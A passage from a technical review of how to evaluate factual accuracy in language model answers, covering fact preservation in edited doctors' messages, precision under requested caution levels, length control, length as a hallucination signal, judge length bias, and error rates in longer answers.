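All four models' edits contained more facts than the originals, but three of the models also dropped about a fifth of what the doctor had written. This loss would not have shown up in the total number of facts.

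Short replies gained proportionally the most facts. For replies under 200 characters, the edited version had on average 1.45 (Gemini) to 1.90 (Qwen) times as many facts as the original, while for replies over 600 characters the ratio was close to 1. Luo and colleagues suggest that models treat a brief reply as incomplete and try to fill it in. For every model except Gemini, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short replies than on long ones. Mistral's was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at all lengths, even though it also expanded short replies. This is possible because one original fact can support several facts in the edited version, so a higher count doesn't always mean new information.

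Stronger requests for empathy had a similar effect on Gemini. With a prompt for "extreme" empathy, its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78 while recall stayed stable. An evaluation that checked only whether the output kept the doctor's information would have missed this drop.

Gemini's lead in the table is less certain than it appears, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also extracted and checked the facts for all four models, including itself. Human reviewers checked only Llama's edits. Two machine learning researchers agreed with the checker on 84% of the facts it had marked as added and 73% of those it had marked as lost, so the automatic counts are probably somewhat too high. Two urologists, who did not see the automatic results, found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of the 163 edited replies. The most common problem, in 13 replies, was a recommendation for follow-up care that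 the doctor had not made.

### Accuracy at several levels of caution

Even a full profile usually describes a model under one prompt. Suppose one system writes biographies with 10 claims, 90% of them accurate, and another writes biographies with 30 claims, 70% of them accurate. The first system's higher accuracy may reflect better knowledge of its subjects, or just more caution. To find out, one could prompt the second system to aim for 90% accuracy. If it still makes 20 claims at that level of accuracy, it is better than the first system at that level, and if it makes only 5, it is worse.

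Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison by requesting several levels of accuracy and plotting the factual precision of the answers against the number of claims in them. They used Mistral-7B to write biographies, which they scored with FActScore. To create training data, they had the model write a biography, split it into claims, and asked the model how likely each claim was to be true. They then removed the claims it was least confident in, one at a time, until the rest reached a given level of accuracy. They trained the model on these shortened biographies, each paired with a prompt that named the level.

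The table shows how often an answer reached the requested level.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Level in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Level in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Before training, the model's accuracy didn't consistently rise when the prompt asked for higher accuracy. After training it did, although most answers still missed the requested level. Oddly, the strictest request, in the last row, was met most often, possibly because a very short answer can be entirely correct.

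On the plot, the trained model's curve lies on or outside the untrained model's, so the trained model makes at least as many claims at the same level of accuracy. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is not large. It is clearest at high accuracy, where the untrained model never gave a fully accurate biography. A single point for each model could not show where one model's advantage is largest, or whether two curves cross, which would make one model better for cautious use and the other better for detailed answers.

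The number of claims on the plot includes false ones, so 30 claims at 70% accuracy means 21 supported claims. It also includes obvious truths, so a plot of precision against coverage would be more informative where a reliable list of reference facts exists. The experiment covers one small model and one type of question.

### Choosing between systems

A profile sometimes shows which system is best, although the main objection to profiles is that they don't. If one system is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, it ranks higher whatever weights a reader gives the measures. In the message-editing results, Gemini preserved the most facts and added the fewest unsupported ones, so it ranks above the other three. Llama likewise ranks above Mistral.

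Neither Llama nor Qwen ranks strictly above the other, because Qwen preserved one more of the 934 original facts but also added 95 more unsupported ones. The one-fact difference is well within the checker's error. Researchers can decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie, and with almost any reasonable margin Llama would rank above Qwen.

The more measures a profile has, the less often one system matches or beats another on all of them. Lai and colleagues report five measures for five models on their full set of questions, and no model matches or beats any other on all five. Qwen2-7B, for example, had higher coverage than TxGemma-9B (0.565 versus 0.542) and a slightly lower share of biased facts in its answers, but it repeated more of the biased facts from the left-leaning, center and right-leaning articles.

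Ranking such systems requires a weight for each type of error. If each missing fact in the invented answers loses 1 point and each fabricated claim loses w points, A loses 5 points, B loses 2 + 4w and C loses 10w. C is the best answer if w is below 1/3, B if w is between 1/3 and 3/4, and A if w is above 3/4. Someone who considers a fabrication and an omission equally bad (w = 1) should therefore choose A.

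Researchers could make any of the three answers rank first by choosing w after seeing the results, so they should state w in advance. If they also publish the separate counts, a reader with other priorities can recalculate the ranking with a different w.

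## Holding length fixed before comparing answers

Length can affect most of the other measures, even when each is scored separately. If one prompt produces 60-word answers and another produces 200-word answers, a difference in their scores may reflect only the number of words. Some researchers therefore use length control, which means making the answers equally long, or adjusting the scores for length, before comparing anything else.

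### Length as a hallucination detector

Some evidence that length distorts evaluation comes from research on hallucination detectors. These methods estimate whether an answer is wrong from signs of uncertainty in the model, without checking the answer against sources. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, and EigenScore measures similar variation in the model's internal activity.

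*The Illusion of Progress* compared such detectors with signals based only on length. It tested two small models on short factual questions from three datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were wrong. The table shows each signal's average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

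| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral, average length was better at detecting wrong answers than both perplexity and EigenScore. For Llama, it came fairly close to both. Semantic entropy did better than average length for both models.

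A detector that barely beats a word count may be measuring little besides length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. But a correlation doesn't prove that a score measures only length, because wrong answers can be both longer and less confident. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a confidence score correlated weakly with length (−0.13 to −0.16) on one set of questions, and the correlation nearly disappeared once the analysis controlled for correctness. On another set, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

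A stricter test compares right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) sorted answers into length bins and matched hallucinated with non-hallucinated answers inside each bin. Length alone then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so a detector could do better only by using something other than length. Some signals stop predicting errors once length is controlled for. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors in Qwen3-8B's solutions to math problems with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a statistical adjustment for length.

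Labels marking which answers are wrong can also depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labeling errors favor no detector, but errors correlated with a detector's scores distort its result. For example, ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark long answers as wrong. One common uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which makes long answers look uncertain. A correct long answer can therefore be both labeled wrong and scored as uncertain.

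In their own tests, length did well as a detector when the labels came from overlap scores but ranked last when they came from language models. This conflicts with the table above, where the labels also came from a language model. One possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. Either way, new detectors should have to beat length as a baseline, but length is not a dependable way to find errors.

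Length also predicts errors when one false claim is enough to label a whole answer as hallucinated, because longer answers usually contain more claims. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, 23% of five-claim answers and 64% of 20-claim answers will contain at least one false claim. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports a hallucination rate of 27% in the shortest fifth of one model's answers and 85% in the longest fifth. These rates don't show that a larger share of the claims in the long answers was false.

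When all the answers are short, length may predict nothing. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 on narrow questions with short answers.

### Do judges prefer longer text?

Language models that compare two answers often choose the longer one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The judges chose the longer summary about 74% of the time.

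Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can contain more of the article. One of the four summarizers, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote first drafts with a median length of 23% of the target, so a judge could reasonably prefer a summary several times as long. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't separate good reasons for choosing the longer summary from bias.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using school math questions, where a correct answer can be longer without adding anything that matters. Five reward models scored an incorrect answer to each question, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose correct one (477 words). An older model did no better than chance at preferring the concise correct answer to the incorrect one, but it preferred the verbose correct answer to the incorrect one much more often.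 Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. As with the learned translation metrics, lowering the scores of long answers would worsen these newer models' bias.

Scores that count how many required points an answer makes can also rise with length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. From concise to detailed answers, the median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose. If a doctor needs the additional points, the longer answers are better, and correcting for length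 would hide that improvement.

The same paper plots score per 2,000 characters for each model. On that measure, the invented answer A scores 2.8 for coverage and B scores 1.3, even though B covers more of the required facts. Dividing by length favors dense answers, so it suits a reader who is short of time better than one who needs a complete answer.

### Requesting a length and enforcing it

The most direct way to control length is to ask for a certain number of words, count the words in the answer, and have the model try again if it misses the target. Counting is necessary because models often miss.

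Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. For requests to write exactly a given number of words, an answer whose length deviates from the target by a fraction d scores

- 100 × exp(5d), if it is too short (d is negative)
- 100 × exp(−2d), if it is too long

An answer that is 10% too short or 25% too long scores 61, and 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best, o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed the target by an average of 13%. Models did far better when the request set only a maximum. GPT-4o, for example, scored 97.0 on "at most" requests and 49.1 on exact ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

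The wording and unit of a length limit also affect how closely models follow it. In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarize 100 technical papers in 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the target, and of three wordings they tried with one model, "in exactly N words" worked best. Models also followed limits in words much better than limits in tokens. With no limit, repeated summaries of the same paper ranged from about 25% shorter to 38% longer than the median, so a single answer is a poor estimate of the length a prompt typically produces.

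Sentence limits are easier to follow but control length only loosely. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) asked Llama-3-8B for a one-sentence summary, and it wrote exactly one sentence 99% of the time. Those sentences averaged 50 words, compared with 22 words per sentence in eight-sentence summaries, so the eight-sentence summaries were only about 3.5 times as long. As an alternative to rewriting, they also describe generating several answers and keeping the one closest to the target length.

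Zarei and colleagues set the target length of each summary at 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft. If the draft missed the target by more than 10%, the program sent the model the count, the target and the difference, with a request for a rewrite. After five failed drafts, the program started over with a lower stated limit. Of the 800 summaries, 796 ended up within 10% of the target.

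| Model | First drafts within 10% of target | Median length of first draft, as a share of target | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.1 |

The first column overstates how often the models failed to follow the length instruction. The prompt asked for a summary "in at most" a given number of words, and most of the misses were shorter than that number, which the prompt allowed. A researcher who wants answers of equal length has to ask for an exact number of words.

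With the target length enforced, the longer summary won about 57% of the time instead of 74%. The average gap between winners and losers shrank from 13 to 14 words to about one word. The tolerance may explain part of the remaining preference for longer summaries, since one summary could still be up to 22% longer than the other (110% of the target versus 90%).

The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't cleanly measure how much bias the procedure removed, because rewriting also changed the content. A typical GLM draft had to be made about four times as long by adding material from the article. Equal length also didn't ensure that the verdicts reflected quality. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two length-matched summaries, the judges reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

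### Adjusting the scores for length

If nobody can regenerate the answers, one option is to compare only those of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for medical models and the general models they came from. The medical version of EuroLLM-22B beat the original on 59.0% of all questions, according to one judge model, but on only 45.5% of those where the two answers had similar lengths. But matching can discard most of the data. In four of the comparisons, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length.

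Regression uses all the answers to estimate how the score changes with length, then removes the predicted effect. For example, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) models a judge's score as the sum of a constant, a method effect, a model effect and a coefficient times length, then sets the length term to zero.

A similar approach works for pairwise verdicts. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a length-controlled win rate that splits a judge's preference into the models' abilities, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The effect of length levels off as the difference in length grows. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the length adjustment built into Arena-Hard-v2, a chatbot benchmark, to check whether its results held up. Like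 the length normalization of ROUGE, these methods aim to correct for length, but they estimate its effect from the scores or verdicts themselves instead of from random summaries.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, provide an example in which the adjustment reverses the result. They had GPT-5.1 answer 50 questions from retrieved passages under three prompts. One asked for a short sentence, one gave no guidance on length, and one asked for a detailed answer with supporting facts. The questions and passages were the same each time. GPT-5.1 then judged what share of each answer's claims the passages supported, which is the answer's faithfulness score. Using all 150 answers, the researchers fitted a line relating this score to the logarithm of the answer's length in tokens. The adjusted score is

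score − b × (log length − average log length)

where b is the slope of the line.

| Prompt | Average length (tokens) | Faithfulness | Adjusted faithfulness | Correlation between length and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 | −0.06 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 | −0.06 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 | −0.46 |

Verbose answers were the least faithful before the adjustment and the most faithful after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that concise answers only appeared better because they contain fewer claims to verify. That explanation doesn't fit the measure, because faithfulness is already a share of the claims. If every claim had an 80% chance of being supported, the expected score would be 0.8 whether an answer had three claims or thirty. The verbose answers scored lower before the adjustment because the passages supported a smaller share of their claims.

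The reversal happens because the fitted line predicts that faithfulness will fall by about 0.29 from the concise to the verbose prompt, but it fell by only 0.18, so the verbose answers score higher after the adjustment. But length had almost no relationship with faithfulness among the concise answers or among the neutral ones. Applying one slope to all three groups therefore lowers the concise answers' scores for a pattern that doesn't appear among them. The prompts also produced such different lengths that there were probably few concise and verbose answers of the same length to compare.

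The sample is too small to establish that the order reverses. A second regression in the study, which also accounts for the prompt and the dataset, estimates a drop of 0.126 per 100 extra tokens. Verbose answers average 209 more tokens than concise ones, which predicts a drop of 0.26 and would put verbose answers ahead by 0.08 at equal length. The slope has a standard error of 0.033 per 100 tokens, and that uncertainty alone gives a 95% range of roughly −0.05 to 0.22 for the verbose answers' lead, so they could also be slightly behind.

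The results also rest on a single judge, GPT-5.1, which wrote the answers itself. In a separate check on 50 answers, its scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.77 with those of two human annotators. In another check, on 220 examples, the correlation with Claude Opus 4.7 was only 0.44. These overall correlations don't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on long answers, which matters most here.

### When the prompt itself changes the length

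Levy and colleagues changed only the prompt, so the raw fall of 0.18 estimates the whole effect of asking for detail instead of one short sentence. Some of that effect may come from length, if the detailed prompt leads the model to write more and the additional sentences go beyond the passages. Adjusting for length removes that part, so even with a larger sample and several judges, the adjusted scores would not show what happens when someone switches prompts.

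Suppose a model answers a question with ten claims, one of which is fabricated. When asked for more detail, it adds 20 claims, five of which are fabricated. The share of fabricated claims doubles from 10% to 20% (6 of 30). If any other prompt that drew out 30 claims would also have led to six fabrications, an analysis that adjusts for length will correctly show that the request for detail has no effect beyond making the answer longer, even though a user who adopts the prompt still gets six fabrications instead of one.

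Length is a mediator here, a step between the cause and the outcome, and adjusting for a mediator can also introduce errors. For example, when the retrieved passages contain little of what a question asks for, a model might write more and rely on what it learned in training. Longer answers would then be less faithful because of the poor passages, but the regression would attribute the difference to length. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes its finding about length as an adjusted association, not a causal effect, because the study did not assign lengths at random.

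Which comparison to use depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| What happens to accuracy if a user switches prompts? | Raw scores under both prompts |
| Does the prompt have an effect apart from length? | Both prompts at the same enforced lengths, or adjusted scores if the assumptions are plausible |
| Does a judge favor length for its own sake? | Versions of an answer that differ in length but not in substance |
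| Does a detector add anything to a word count? | Right and wrong answers of matched length |

A prompt can affect faithfulness in ways that length doesn't explain. In another comparison, Levy and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to cite a passage for every claim and to say so if the passages were insufficient. This prompt encouraged longer answers, but they scored 0.774 for faithfulness, compared with 0.613 for answers to a prompt that asked for one concise sentence. Adjusting for length reduced the difference from 0.161 to 0.109.

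A more reliable way to separate the two effects is to vary length and instructions independently, for example by requesting both 50 and 250 words, with and without the instruction to cite passages, and regenerating answers that miss the target length. The developers of the BAFE checker varied the requested length of biographies but not the other instructions, which isolates the effect of asking for more words. Fixing the length can still affect the content. If a question takes 40 words to answer, a model given a 250-word target has 210 words left to fill, and it may pad the answer or make something up where it would normally have stopped.

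## Whether longer answers contain a larger share of false claims

A 500-word answer will usually contain more false claims than a 100-word answer to the same question, because it makes more claims. The number of false claims alone therefore doesn't show whether a larger share of the longer answer's claims is false.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories by language models and found that the number grew roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per page stayed about the same. In *HalluCXR*, the chest X-ray study, 97.3% of the longest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, but a longer answer has more chances to contain one, so this figure alone doesn't show that a larger share of its claims are false.

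*AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) tests AI agents on financial questions. It calls a claim unconfirmed if nothing the agent retrieved supports it and outside evidence doesn't confirm it either. For one model, Kimi K3, the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the quarter of answers with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most, but the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

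### Asking GPT-4o for 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues, who developed the BAFE checker, tested directly whether longer answers contain a larger share of false claims. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts differed only in the length they requested, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Factual precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

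Even small declines like these make a large difference to the number of unsupported claims. The table shows this for biographies, assuming 20 claims per 100 words.

| Requested length | Factual precision | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 20 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 40 | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 |

The longest biography has five times as many claims as the shortest, but about 4.8 times as many supported claims and 8.6 times as many unsupported ones. These ratios are the same whatever the number of claims per 100 words, as long as that number doesn't change with length. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives 4.9 times as many supported claims and 8.2 times as many unsupported ones.

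The table also suggests that most of the decline happens early. Going from 100 to 200 words adds 20 claims, of which about 10% are unsupported. Going from 200 to 500 words adds another 60, of which about 11% are unsupported. Claims added after the first 100 words are roughly twice as likely to be unsupported as the earlier ones (5.5%), but the rate rises only slightly beyond 200 words. One likely reason is that a short biography consists mostly of the best-known facts about a person.

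Here too, a claim marked "unsupported" may be true. BAFE's labels differed from those of human annotators on about 11% of claims, which is more than the share it marked as unsupported in any of these biographies. Its mistakes may be more common in longer biographies, because these probably contain more obscure details and a checker is more likely to miss the evidence for those. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from true claims that are hard to confirm.

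### Testing three explanations

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three reasons why precision might fall: one error might lead to others, a long preceding text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of facts it can recall reliably.

To see whether errors lead to more errors, they wrote each biography as a series of zeros (supported claims) and ones (unsupported claims) and calculated its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value is related to the one k places later:

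r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value at position t and x̄ is the average of the series. The coefficient for neighboring claims (k = 1) was around 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was close to zero for claims further apart. Unsupported claims therefore tend to come in small clusters. This could happen because one error causes the next, or because neighboring claims are often about the same obscure film or job.

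In a second test, the researchers changed the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

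Opening with a false date of birth had almost no effect on the rest of the biography, but few later statements depend on the exact date. A biography that began by giving an actor the wrong profession would probably contain more errors.

To test whether preceding text makes GPT-4o less accurate, the researchers asked it for biographies in two sections. The second section, on the person's career, was always about 200 words, while the first, on early life or personal life, varied in length. When the early-life section grew from 100 to around 400 words, precision on the career section barely changed (92.50% to 92.26%). When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. Adding a few hundred words of earlier text therefore did not noticeably reduce GPT-4o's accuracy.

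The test for running out of facts kept each answer at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about their career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each spent 200 words on early life and 200 on career, with the order reversed in the second. Both conditions therefore produced a total of about 400 words on each topic.

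| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Covering two topics reduced the share of unsupported claims by about a sixth in both rows. All the answers were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The test is good evidence that the amount of text GPT-4o has to write on one topic affects the precision of its biographies.

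The paper provides weaker evidence about what the model knows. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see whether it lacked the relevant knowledge. The model might instead know a fact but fail to retrieve it correctly in a long passage, or the extra details might be true but poorly documented online. One of the paper's examples fits the retrieval explanation better. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became a chief justice, but the 100-word version gives February 2010 as the start of his time in that post. Asking the model about each unsupported claim in a separate question would help to distinguish these explanations.

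Other results fit the idea that precision falls when a model has to write more than it knows. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were often less accurate on the biographies than on LongFact topics, possibly because many of the people are little known. Luo and colleagues also found lower precision on short doctors' messages in three of four models, although Gemini stayed accurate.

### The same questions, asked alone and together

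When a model chooses what to write, a longer answer contains different facts from a shorter one, and the additional facts may be harder to get right. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, avoid this problem by asking for the same facts in short and long answers. They prepared five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. They asked 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters these questions twice, once separately and once combined into a single request. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator more than 90% of the time.

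All but the two smallest models did better when asked the questions separately, and those two did badly either way. On 73% to 78% of the questions, a model was right both times or wrong both times, more often wrong. On most of the rest, it was right when asked separately but wrong in the combined answer, so it had some knowledge that it failed to use.

In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. This is a much steeper decline than in GPT-4o's biographies, but part of it may be due to the questions. A language model wrote them from the article and may have begun with the most prominent facts. The 51.3% average on the first questions also suggests that they were easier than the rest, since most models answered only 30% to 50% of all the separate questions correctly. Comparing accuracy on each question when asked alone would show how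 much of the decline is due to position.

Accuracy also varied with the preceding answers. After four correct answers in a row, it rose from a baseline of 30% to 57%, and after three wrong ones it fell from 45% to 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors and successes reinforcing themselves. But a model that has just answered four questions about a topic correctly probably knows the topic well, so it would probably get the fifth right even if the earlier answers had no influence. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to change an earlier answer and check whether the next one changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with the first sentence.

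Both studies found that accuracy can fall as an answer gets longer, but they suggest different causes. Running out of well-known facts can't explain why a model answers a question correctly when asked it alone but incorrectly in a combined answer. For these small models, answering several questions at once itself seems to reduce accuracy. GPT-4o showed no such drop when it wrote about a person's career after a long section on something else. It may handle long answers better because it is more capable, but the tasks also differ. A model writing a biography can leave out a detail it is unsure of, whereas the small models had to answer all five questions.

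### Errors later in an answer

Several other studies look at where in an answer errors occur. *Know When To Stop* (2024) found that several Llama 2 models tended to begin with correct facts and switch to incorrect ones later, which it calls semantic drift. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that three models that describe photographs similarly mentioned nonexistent objects more often towards the end of their answers. Its experiments, which changed the image or the preceding text, suggest that context may matter more than length itself.

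Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families on three sets of questions. He estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and how much that share rose by the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on questions similar to LongFact. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points |
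|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The share of unsupported claims rose within the answer for every model, which supports the finding that longer answers are less accurate. Chakrabarti also concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable", but this depends on measuring each model's rise relative to its starting share. The largest model, at 32B, starts so low that a moderate rise more than doubles its share. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model, and the 32B model is still far more accurate than the smaller ones at the end of an answer.

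The paper also argues that errors cause further errors, and that this effect grows with model size. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. These figures are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who describe the effect as weak, because a small correlation can mean that the risk more than doubles. For example, if 9.5% of claims are unsupported and neighboring claims have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of an unsupported claim is about 8.6% after a supported one and 18.6% after an unsupported one.

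Even so, a link between neighboring claims can't explain most of the decline. In Chakrabarti's data, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell to 29% as models got larger. Multiplying this by 1.71 gives a chance of about 50% after an unsupported one. If only the previous claim mattered, the share of unsupported claims would rise from 29% to about 37% within a few claims and then stay there. That is a relative rise of about a quarter, but the share for Qwen3-8B nearly doubled over an answer. Either errors affect claims well beyond the next one, or something else, such as running out of familiar facts, causes most of the decline.

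Chakrabarti favors the explanation that one unsupported claim leads to others, and tested it with an intervention. While a model was writing, a stronger model scored its candidate words. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the method shifted probability away from the words on which their disagreement was most unusual, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, with almost no change in length. When he applied it only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the errors that would have followed. However, the method also lets the stronger model's knowledge influence the choice of words, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from stopping one error from leading to another.

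*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in false claims towards the end of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The questions came from WildHallucinations, a collection based on what people ask chatbots about. But Chakrabarti tested the same model on the same collection and estimated that the share of unsupported claims rose from 45% to 87%.

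The methods differ in ways that could explain the conflict. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge* grouped answers by length and had too few with more than 12 claims to draw conclusions about them. If accuracy falls mainly in long answers, the paper would have missed the decline. It also checked the claims against different evidence and removed about a fifth of them, such as "He rose to international fame", for being too vague on their own. If vague claims are more common towards the end of an answer and checkers often mark them as unsupported, removing them would make the end look more accurate.

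### Wordy answers to short questions

Length can also predict errors without causing them. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with correct answers of one to three words. Most questions were about a supplied document, such as a research paper or a novel. The researchers told the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response.

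Verbose answers had lower recall than concise ones in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12 percentage points. (One model has identical figures for two datasets, which is probably a copying error.) The gap was largest for Llama-3-70B on questions about research papers, where recall was 56% for concise answers and 28% for verbose ones. Verbose answers had higher recall in a few cases, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about books and films, where the difference was 9 points. Additional words can only raise recall, so the scoring favors verbose answers and is unlikely to explain the overall gap.

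Counting tokens is a crude test of verbosity, since a correct answer can need four tokens. A revised version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare each response with the correct answer and decide whether it contained redundant words. The model's decisions agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 examples. The average gap shrank to 8.6 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on how verbosity is defined.

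The researchers suggest that uncertainty makes answers both longer and less accurate. When a model is confident, one informative word is the most probable first word, and the answer can end there. When it is unsure, the probabilities are spread over many candidates, and it may begin with something safe, such as repeating the question. It then has to keep writing to finish the phrase. One model, asked for the average sentence length in a dataset, replied "Average sentence length: 16.5 words" when the correct figure was 15.5. Other typical responses were vague ("It is very large" when asked for a dataset's size) or listed several guesses.

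Measurements of uncertainty support this explanation. The researchers used perplexity for the open models and the variation among repeated answers for a closed one. Both rose with the length of the answer, most sharply at around three tokens. But the evidence is correlational, so difficult questions could be making a model uncertain, wordy and wrong without the uncertainty itself adding any words. Either way, the extra words didn't cause the error, since shortening the reply about sentence length to "16.5" would leave it just as wrong.

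The same explanation may apply to *The Illusion of Progress*, where wrong answers to short factual questions also tended to be longer. It applies less well to GPT-4o's biographies, because the researchers set their length, so it didn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

Verbosity can be a useful sign of errors even if it doesn't cause them. Zhang and colleagues had a weaker model answer first and passed the question to a stronger one if the answer was verbose. On the questions about research papers, Mistral-7B gave verbose answers 64% of the time and GPT-4o 32%, but the combination only 17%.

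### Comparisons between models, and newer agents

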